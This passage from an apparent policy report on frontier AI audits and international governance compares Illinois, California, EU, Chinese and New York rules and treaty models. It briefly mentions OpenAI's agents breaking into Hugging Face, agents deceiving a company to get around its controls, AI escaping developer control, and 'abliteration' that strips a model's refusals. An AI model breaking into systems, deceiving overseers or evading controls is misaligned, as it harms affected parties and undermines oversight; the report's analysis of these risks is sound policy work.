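Illinois defines independence narrowly. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the fee depend on the result. The company still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. The Act doesn't mention consulting contracts, so it is unclear whether a firm like Accenture, which sells services built on Claude, would have a "financial interest" in Anthropic. The Act also doesn't bar auditors who used to work for the company or hope to work there, but the audit report must name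 everyone who took part and disclose their conflicts of interest.

Auditors are entitled to everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published under the Act. But the company may require them to read documents on its premises and take no notes away.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Even the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency are entitled only to a redacted copy. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, but Illinois requires neither.

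A bad audit report doesn't block a model's release. The attorney general can sue a company that skips the audit, misleads the public or breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The higher maximum is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers, and a far smaller share for the largest. Members of the public can't sue under the Act.

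These penalties give companies a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking a strict framework but not for writing a vague one. The Act offsets this a little by making companies publish their frameworks and justify any material change. A company that weakened its thresholds after a model had crossed them would have to publicly explain why.

The state will learn less about accidents than the audit rule might suggest. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but most parts of the Illinois definition require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

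### California and Virginia

The governor signed California's main frontier AI law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds as the Illinois law, which borrowed heavily from it. Large developers must publish a safety framework, describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and disclose with each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require an audit, and a company could truthfully disclose that no outside evaluators were involved. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation.

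Supporters call this approach "trust but verify". As Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explains it, California trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, makes them disclose the evidence, and lets government bodies check their claims. The argument for starting this way is that nobody yet knows which rules would work, and disclosure produces evidence for better ones. But the state can't verify much without skilled evaluators, and the same report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. (Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the state office that receives companies' incident reports. The report discloses all three moves.)

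California added two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private bodies that some federal bills would make compulsory. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide what an IVO must show to be approved and when it should lose that approval. An IVO must be free of the assessed company's control. It may charge that company market rates, but the payment can't depend on the findings.

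California will approve IVOs to assess AI, but the law states explicitly that no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office, therefore somewhat overstates the law by presenting it as a national first for independent assessments of AI.

Earlier versions of SB 813 were much more ambitious. The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the bill first let the state attorney general appoint private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence against the lawsuit. A later version replaced that defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to rebut. A new state commission then replaced the certifiers and the presumption. It would have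 written both minimum standards for AI systems and more demanding ones, according to a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law has no commission. Instead, the agency will identify existing standards, with advice from working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The liability defence was probably the strongest incentive in the original bill, since companies would have paid well for protection from lawsuits. It was also the most dangerous part, because a developer could have chosen the most lenient certifier and then used the certificate to defend itself in court against people its model had harmed. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit as evidence but doesn't have to accept it as proof. This is a sensible compromise, though it leaves companies with much less reason to want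 an audit.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out an audit of a company's compliance with California's AI requirements without joining a public register. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains the most detailed independence rules of any American AI law described here:

- Auditors may not assess their own work, such as a control they helped to design.
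- A person working on an audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company during it.
- A firm may not assign someone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months.
- Auditors must turn down work if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

The rule on job negotiations would have applied to the METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic while assessing it, if METR's assessment had counted as an audit under the law. An earlier draft also banned auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the legislature removed that ban. An auditor can therefore start negotiating for a job with the company within days of finishing a report.

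Joining the register will be easy because applicants don't have to pass a test. They must describe their services, the standards they use and the basis for any claims about their accuracy. Registered auditors must have competent staff, and the state can remove those who break the rules after giving them a chance to correct the problem. Licensed accountants can instead follow their own profession's rules on independence and competence. This will help large accounting firms enter the market, although an accounting licence doesn't show that its holder can test an AI model.

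AB 1405 also requires auditors to list what they failed to examine and what evidence they couldn't get. Such a list would have been useful in several of the assessments companies have commissioned. But the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it.

Illinois will require audits but will not approve the auditors, while audits will be voluntary in California, which will approve and register auditors. The first Illinois audits will be due before California's register opens. A developer could meet Illinois's requirement by using a California-approved IVO, and this might become normal if customers or insurers preferred it.

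Virginia currently requires no outside checks. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend a bill, which lawmakers may consider in early 2027. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on the Illinois and California bills.

### The White House accord

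At the federal level, all outside checks are voluntary. President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a framework for testing frontier models before release, but developers are not legally required to take part.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

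1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

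The fourth layer resembles the audit committees that American companies have had to maintain since Enron. It could be valuable because an auditor who reports to independent directors is harder to silence than one who reports to the managers being audited. But the accord apparently does not specify who hires the auditor, whereas Congress gave that job to the audit committee after Enron.

In the third layer, an auditor checks whether the company's controls work, which is a better test than whether the company followed its own document. But the auditor reports to the board, not the public, so outsiders may never learn of a serious flaw that the directors decide to accept.

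Companies face no legal consequences for a bad result or for ignoring the accord altogether, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the text leaves room for future laws. The signatories and the White House seemed to disagree about how much they had achieved. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

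Since the accord doesn't define what makes an auditor qualified or independent, Desai wants the signatories to agree on minimum qualifications, require auditors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, and have someone independent review the quality of the audits. Otherwise, customers might mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole system. Her firm sells this kind of audit and would benefit from rules that excluded less established competitors, but her criticism is right and easy to check against the laws. Even the minimal Illinois rule forbids a fee that depends on the audit's result, and the accord has no equivalent.

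Two weeks after the signing, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) discussed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and leading AI companies. Londono described it as a voluntary path towards a standard for self-regulation. He welcomed it in many ways but found that it left questions unanswered. The commitment's different name and later date suggest that it is a separate document that builds on the accord, but this isn't certain. The signatories' deadlines for hiring auditors and setting internal standards may come from it, since early reports of the accord don't mention them.

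A French-led agreement in November was no stricter. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier AI alone. The Next Web reported that the declaration promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both agreements, but Google and Meta signed only the American one.

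### The European Union

The AI Act lets providers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance. Article 43 sorts high-risk systems into three groups.

For software that sorts job applicants, scores borrowers, marks exams or helps decide who gets welfare benefits, the provider assesses its own system, and no outsider has to examine it before it goes on sale. The provider checks its quality management, technical documents and design process against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark.

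A provider of a biometric system, such as software that identifies faces in a crowd or is said to read emotions, may assess the system itself if it fully applies harmonised standards. If the standards don't exist, or the provider follows only some of them, it must go to a notified body, one of the private certifiers that Europe also uses for medical devices. For police and immigration authorities, a public regulator does this job. Since the standards are late, any biometric provider that had to comply today would need a notified body. Publishing the standards will reduce the number of compulsory outside checks.

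AI that performs a safety function in a product such as a lift is assessed under the procedure for that product. If a notified body already had to assess the product, it now examines the AI too.

Notified bodies must meet stricter conditions than auditors in Illinois. They must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and they may not offer consultancy that conflicts with their work. They can refuse a certificate, which keeps the system off the market, and can suspend or withdraw one later. A certificate lasts at most five years, or four for biometric systems, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. The provider still chooses and pays its notified body, as PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland.

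Self-assessment is a reasonable choice because thousands of companies will sell high-risk systems and there are few qualified certifiers. Medical devices already face a shortage of notified bodies because the law demands more outside checks than they can perform. Public authorities can also examine a self-assessed AI system later, order it off the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but they have to find the bad systems first. A provider may even classify its system as not high-risk if it believes the system doesn't materially influence decisions about people. It then only has to document its reasons and register itself and the system in an EU database.

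The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, poses "systemic risk". The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act doesn't require the provider to hire an outsider for any of this. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice have promised to use independent external evaluators, except when the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or when they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter because there are so few evaluators.

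The AI Office is the more important check. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers and fine those that refuse. If the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model through the provider's interface or by other technical means, including source code. It can then order the provider to reduce the risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

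METR and the other private evaluators lack this legal right of access. A company that refused the AI Office access, as Anthropic reportedly did with the British institute, could face a fine on the same scale. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600 million, about 200 times the largest single penalty in Illinois. But companies don't need the Office's approval to release a model, and the Office doesn't have to examine any particular model. The quality of its checks will depend on its staff and its willingness to confront American companies and their government.

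### China's check before release

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require a company to complete a security assessment and register before it gives the public access to a service capable of shaping public opinion. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

The company first tests the service itself or pays a third party to do so. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from February 2024, set out the method until a national standard replaced it in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set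 of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The 5% limit stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything.

The company sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The office also puts questions to the model before the service can register. The government publishes a list of registered services but not their test results. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered.

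This test is better designed than much of what Western laws require. It has numerical pass marks, it checks both that a model refuses the questions it should refuse and that it answers the ones it should answer, and a public body repeats it. The sample is also large enough for its purpose. A model that gave acceptable answers only 88% of the time would have about a 3% chance of scoring at least 90% on 1,000 independent questions.

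The first category on China's list of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", including anything that might undermine the state. Other categories cover discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing, but the test mainly covered what a chatbot tells its users. It wouldn't show whether an AI agent could escape its developer's control. The assessor is also a political authority that isn't independent of the government. China has shown that a state can test hundreds of models before release, but also that it can use this power for censorship as easily as for safety.

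### What happened in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an automated tool to screen job applicants or employees for promotion to have had the tool audited for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects men and women, and people of different races. The auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer with a badly biased tool could satisfy it by publishing the figures, though the employer might still break discrimination laws.

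For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and the required notices from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The audit is compulsory only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, which under the city's rules means roughly that the tool's output outweighs every other factor. An employer can decide that its recruiters have the final say and so it doesn't need an audit. Nobody outside the company can check this, so a missing report might mean that the employer uses no such tool, uses one that falls outside the definition, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

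Employers also have good reasons not to publish their audits. A published audit that shows bias could help a rejected applicant win a lawsuit, whereas the fine for not publishing is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, with each day counting separately. The city was also unlikely to notice violations. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

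Illinois has avoided some of these mistakes. Its audit rule depends on computing power and revenue, so a company can't escape it by reinterpreting what its model does. The state will publish a list of the large developers that have filed the required disclosures, and people would probably notice if a famous AI company were missing. The rule will cover only a handful of companies, which makes them easier to watch than every employer in New York.

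A company's revenue is much easier to check than the computing power it used to train a model. Outside researchers can estimate the computing power only with wide margins of error, while the company knows the real figure. If a developer falsely told Illinois that its newest model fell just below 10²⁶ operations, the state would need either an inspector who could read the training records or an employee willing to report the lie. The Act protects employees who do that, but it gives the right to see the records to an auditor, and the company doesn't have to hire one until it admits that it was over the threshold.

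## Could one set of rules work in every country?

Illinois, the EU and China check different things, and none of them can inspect a developer outside its jurisdiction. A dangerous model built elsewhere could still harm their residents, which is the main argument for rules that cover every country. Such rules could take three forms.

Countries could adopt identical rules, as the EU's 27 members do under the AI Act. They could agree on minimum rules and let each country add its own. Or they could accept each other's certificates, which is called mutual recognition. This can work even when their rules differ. Under a 1998 agreement, for example, American laboratories can test some electronic products against European requirements, and the EU accepts the results.

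Countries could apply the imaginary protocol, which withholds any model able to answer more than 100 of 500 questions about pathogens, in three ways. Under identical rules, every country would use the same questions and limit. Under a shared minimum, Japan could set a stricter limit of 50. Under mutual recognition, Japan would accept a Canadian tester's certificate without repeating the test. Identical rules require the most agreement, because governments would have to settle every political question as well as the technical ones. A shared minimum requires agreement only about the worst dangers, and mutual recognition requires trust in foreign testers.

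### Aviation and nuclear material

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards for aircraft, pilots and airports under a 1944 treaty. Its 36-member council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object. A country that doesn't comply must tell ICAO how its rules differ. Members must accept one another's airworthiness certificates if the issuing country meets the minimum standards.

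Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited governments, checking whether each has adequate aviation laws, enough trained inspectors and a way to fix the problems they find. The average score is roughly 70%, so even in aviation many countries fall well short of rules they have formally accepted.

Most of the pressure to comply comes from other countries, which can refuse to let a badly supervised airline land. In June 2015 ICAO publicly flagged a serious safety concern about how Thailand licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea had already restricted new Thai flights, and in December the FAA barred Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. Thailand rechecked its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017. The FAA didn't restore Thailand's safety rating until 2025.

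The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the other common model. OpenAI's leaders suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) that the world would eventually need something like it for AI. But the IAEA does two very different jobs, advising countries on how to run reactors safely and inspecting nuclear material to check that nobody is turning it into weapons.

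The IAEA's safety advice is mostly voluntary. The agency publishes standards and sends teams of experts to nuclear plants when a government invites them. After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed a treaty amendment that would have set stricter design requirements for reactors. Governments couldn't agree on it, and in 2015 they issued a non-binding declaration instead.

The weapons inspections, called safeguards, are compulsory for countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each country declares its nuclear material. Inspectors count and weigh it, take samples, and put seals and cameras on stores. They aim to notice quickly if enough for a bomb has gone missing, which the IAEA sets at 8 kg for plutonium. The IAEA's board can report a violator to the UN Security Council.

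Countries accept this partly because they want the same assurance about their neighbours, and partly because the main suppliers won't sell reactors or fuel to most countries that refuse full inspections. The system has had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme beside its declared sites until 1991, which led the IAEA to seek wider powers to look for undeclared activity. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

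Inspectors could monitor AI training by counting chips, much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed. They would draw around 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide in one building, but a developer could spread them across several. Newer chips and better training methods keep reducing the number of chips needed, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were computing.

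The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five countries that already had nuclear weapons when it was negotiated. They accept inspections only at sites they volunteer. An AI treaty with a similar exemption for the leading powers would leave out the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based.

### Medicines and secure software

Drug regulators have agreed on common standards for evidence while still making their own decisions. In 1990, regulators and industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Experts from both groups draft guidelines on topics such as how to run a clinical trial. After a public consultation, only the regulators can adopt the final text, and each then puts it into effect in its own jurisdiction. China's regulator joined in 2017.

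The ICH can't fine anybody. Regulators commit to its guidelines when they join, and companies press them to follow through because one set of trials and one standard application format can then serve many markets. Each regulator still decides for itself whether to approve a drug. For example, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021, and later that year the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended refusing it on much the same evidence. Such splits are rare, though. Mwango Kashoki and colleagues (2020) compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 applications and found that they eventually agreed on 98%.

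The Common Criteria, a standard for testing the security of IT products, come with a mutual recognition agreement. A private laboratory tests a product such as a firewall, a national agency certifies the result, and about 30 other countries accept the certificate. Experts from other members periodically check each certifying agency. Countries without their own laboratories can join as "consuming" members, which accept certificates but don't issue them.

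The agreement isn't legally binding. Governments take part because they want a wider choice of tested products. Manufacturers apply because some government buyers require a certificate, and getting one certificate is cheaper than getting thirty. China uses a national version of the standard but hasn't joined the agreement, which shows that it is easier for countries to use the same test than to trust each other to carry it out.

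Even members don't accept all of one another's certificates. The original agreement covered the lowest four of the standard's seven levels of assurance. Since 2014 it has generally covered only the lowest two, except for kinds of products that members have agreed in detail how to test. Deeper evaluations depend more on the tester's judgement, so their results are harder to compare. Members can also refuse a certificate on national security grounds. Mutual recognition of AI audits might be limited in a similar way. Countries could accept one another's AAL-1 audits, the shallowest level Brundage and colleagues propose, and still insist on doing deeper audits themselves.

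A certificate that every member accepts may also be weak evidence of security. Windows 2000 received certification at the fourth level in October 2002, and ten months later the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in it.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues adapt ICAO's method to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an international body that would set minimum standards for overseeing AI and certify countries that enforced them. National regulators would continue to license and inspect companies. The international body would need far fewer staff than one that tested every model, and would see fewer company secrets.

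Trade restrictions would give countries an incentive to seek certification. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with uncertified AI at any point in the supply chain. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries, and the body could require both bans for certification. Trager and colleagues limit the scheme to civilian AI because governments are unlikely to open military systems to inspection.

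Lists of this kind can hurt the countries on them. The Financial Action Task Force, which they also use as a model, publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that a listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

The AI supply chain suits the export ban better than the import ban. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. A handful of governments could therefore cut off an uncertified country's supply. But the United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022 because of their rivalry, and China might well regard certification as the same embargo under another name. Chinese companies have also kept releasing strong models despite the restrictions.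 Taiwan isn't a member of the UN, so a UN body would struggle to certify it.

Enforcing the import ban would be much harder. A government can block a foreign chatbot, but a customs officer can't tell which AI model wrote the software in a car. Suppose, for illustration, that lax rules would earn a country $10 billion a year and it sells $40 billion of AI-assisted goods a year to certified countries. If importers could identify and block a quarter of those goods, the country would lose as much in sales as it gained. If they could block only a tenth, it would lose $4 billion and have no financial reason to change its rules.

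The scheme would also face an immediate political problem, because the United States would fail today if certification required compulsory outside checks on frontier models. The other members would then have to ban products made with American AI, which would badly hurt their own businesses, or exempt a country that has several of the leading developers. Such a large exemption at the start would leave the scheme with little authority over anyone else. The scheme could begin with an easier requirement, such as incident reporting, and become stricter later, but the first members would still have to be large enough together for exclusion to matter.

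### The diplomacy of late 2026

In September 2026 a group of governments issued a statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), calling for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold, but they did not ask for a body that could stop a release.

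The first published list had 20 countries, among them Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, plus the European Commission. By the next day there were 21, but The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) noted that the United States and China were missing. Altman called for national and international standards in a speech to the UN Security Council that same week, and OpenAI has asked Washington to lead a global effort on standards for self-improving AI, as Stan reports.

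The Paris Call followed on 9 November. The Dutch government's copy on Government.nl lists nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, though early reports gave six countries and ten companies. The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and keep test methods in a shared public repository. Developers also promised that they would be able to shut down models under their control, including during training.

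However, developers promised to follow the safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. The Paris Call therefore sets up cooperation on measurement but leaves each country to decide what a model must achieve. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed.

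Two weeks later, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards those risks require (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

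A year would be very fast, given that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate and nearly two more to enter into force. Guterres can propose a framework but can't make governments negotiate one, and he leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The United States and China can each veto any binding resolution in the Security Council.

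China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). In November Bessent said he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But he stressed that they would keep competing, and Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

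A channel for reporting AI incidents may be the most achievable part of a universal protocol. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. A country gives up little by sending a warning, and neither side has to open its laboratories. Exchanging test methods would require more cooperation. Neither country has offered to let the other inspect its developers or to accept the other's certificates.

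### What national institutes learned by testing together

Governments have made more progress on the technical work. In 2024 several formed a network of AI safety institutes. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July the network completed its first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

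The network's joint tests offer some evidence about whether mutual recognition could work. In the first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same kinds of test on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They found that small differences in how each set up a test could change the scores.

In early 2025, Singapore led the second exercise, which tested safeguards in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The institutes put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two models and had both people and an AI model grade the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that the strength of the safeguards varied by language, as did the agreement between the human and AI graders. The institutes concluded that they needed culturally appropriate translations and clearer instructions for human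 graders.

A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking ability. Agent testing was so new that the institutes focused more on methodological problems than on the models' scores.

These were friendly institutes that planned the work together and had no reason to favour a developer, and they still found it hard to get comparable results. The same difficulty could lead institutes to disagree about whether to certify a model. Suppose two institutes each draw 500 questions at random from the same large bank and fail any model that answers more than 100 correctly. If a model's true success rate is 18%, each institute has about an 11% chance of failing it, so they will reach opposite verdicts about 20% of the time by chance. If one institute's better prompting raises the model's success rate to 22% in its tests, they will disagree about 77%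 of the time.

Disagreement would be much rarer for a model far from the limit. Countries could therefore recognise one another's clear passes and failures, and require a joint retest for any result close to the limit. They could also make testers publish their exact set-up so that a second country could repeat the test. That would remove some of the differences but also give developers more information about how to pass.

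The language results are a reason not to rely on one country's certificate. A model that refuses dangerous requests in English might answer them in Swahili, and an American laboratory might never notice. Countries therefore need local testers as well as a common method, at least for testing safeguards.

### Rivalry and secrecy

A country that slows its AI developers loses ground if its rival doesn't, and it may not trust the rival's promise to do the same. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes American accusations of AI theft as one source of this mistrust, but reports that experts see room to cooperate on shared vulnerabilities such as cybersecurity. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear missiles while they were still enemies, but they could count each other's missile silos by satellite. Satellite images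 can show a large data centre, but not whether the model inside has passed its safety tests.

Sharing test results is also risky. If American testers discovered that a model could break into a widely used industrial control system and reported it in full to an international body, every member would learn of the danger, but their spies would also learn that the attack was possible. But Nguyen and colleagues also warn that if officials are so afraid of such findings that nobody looks for them, an adversary may make the discovery first.

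The IAEA's inspectors face a similar problem. They must keep what they learn confidential, a country can reject a particular inspector, and at sensitive sites the host can cover equipment that is irrelevant to the inspection. An AI body could similarly publish only whether a model passed or failed, and let a few cleared experts from several countries see why. This would be enough for countries that trust those experts, but the rest couldn't check the verdict. Anthropic's redactions to METR's findings have drawn the same complaint.

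Nguyen and colleagues expect US allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards. If they are right, SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, could have trouble setting a world standard even if its tests were excellent.

### Models with public weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models without the company's permission. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a chatbot, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A certificate is also valid only while the model stays unchanged, and users can retrain an open model or remove its safeguards. One technique, "abliteration", alters the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. The developers who signed the Paris Call promised only to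 recognise "the importance of addressing that risk" while keeping the benefits of open models.

The argument for covering every country is strongest for open-weight models. If 40 countries require tests and one doesn't, a developer there can publish weights that people in the other 40 will download within hours. Blocking the download sites probably wouldn't delay a determined criminal, though it would delay a careless user.

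A sensible protocol would test an open model with its safeguards removed, because some users will soon remove them. It would also require the tests before publication, since later monitoring and corrections can't reach private copies. These rules would be stricter than those for a model that stays on its developer's servers. Most open models could still be released, since they are presumably not dangerous enough to fail. But the rules could block the most capable ones, and their developers would complain that this favours closed competitors.

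Open weights also make international checking easier. The network's first two joint tests each used an open model. An institute in Kenya can examine such a model thoroughly without asking an American company for access, and a second institute can repeat the work on an identical copy years later. A blanket ban on open weights would therefore remove the models outsiders can check best.

### Different values and too few testers

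Governments disagree about what AI should be allowed to say. China tests whether chatbots respect "core socialist values", while an American government that imposed a similar test would probably lose in court. No common rule on speech could satisfy both countries. But both governments have good reason to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen or from escaping its developer's control, so a shared set of minimum rules could cover those dangers and leave each country to set its own rules on speech.

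The division won't always be clear. Governments may agree that a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe is too high and still disagree about whether a delay is worth the lost medical research. Poorer countries could reasonably object to a minimum that covers only the risks that worry rich ones. According to Xinhua, Prime Minister Mia Mottley argued at the Barbados summit that all countries should be able to develop, test and use AI in ways they choose.

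Many countries couldn't take part in testing today even if invited. The network of institutes has one African member and none from Latin America or the Caribbean. Participants in Barbados proposed that governments, businesses and charities pay for regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. Countries would also need testers, because the network's guidance is of little use to a government with nobody to apply it.

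A small country could instead accept certificates issued by others, as consuming members of the Common Criteria do. This would cost little and give it better information than it has now. But it would have no independent way to tell whether a foreign certificate was sound, and little influence over the tests. Regional institutes seem better. Ten Caribbean governments, for example, could share one team of testers, who would know the local languages and could hold a seat that none of the ten could fill alone. The UN's scientific panel on AI lets experts from developing countries help assess the evidence, but it doesn't test models.

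### Why several rulebooks might be safer

If every country uses the same flawed test, they could all approve the same dangerous model. In 1960 an American company asked the FDA to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies in dozens of countries before its makers withdrew it, but very few in the United States. A world drug agency might have been as cautious as Kelsey, but it might also have approved thalidomide in every country.

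Mutual recognition can spread errors in the same way. In 2017 researchers found that some Infineon security chips generated encryption keys that an attacker could crack. The chips had high-level Common Criteria certificates, and manufacturers had built them into products around the world for years. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards.

Having different rules in different countries also lets regulators learn from one another. If one country requires outside audits and another relies on disclosure, researchers can compare the results.

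How much protection this gives depends on where the harm falls and who can approve a release. Suppose each of five countries has a test that misses a certain dangerous model 10% of the time, and the tests fail independently. If the model harms only the countries that approve it, the chance that all five are harmed is one in 100,000. But if approval by any one country could lead to a worldwide disaster, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, compared with 10% under a single shared test. Thalidomide therefore supports different national rules for medical chatbots, but offers little support for them when models could help start a pandemic.

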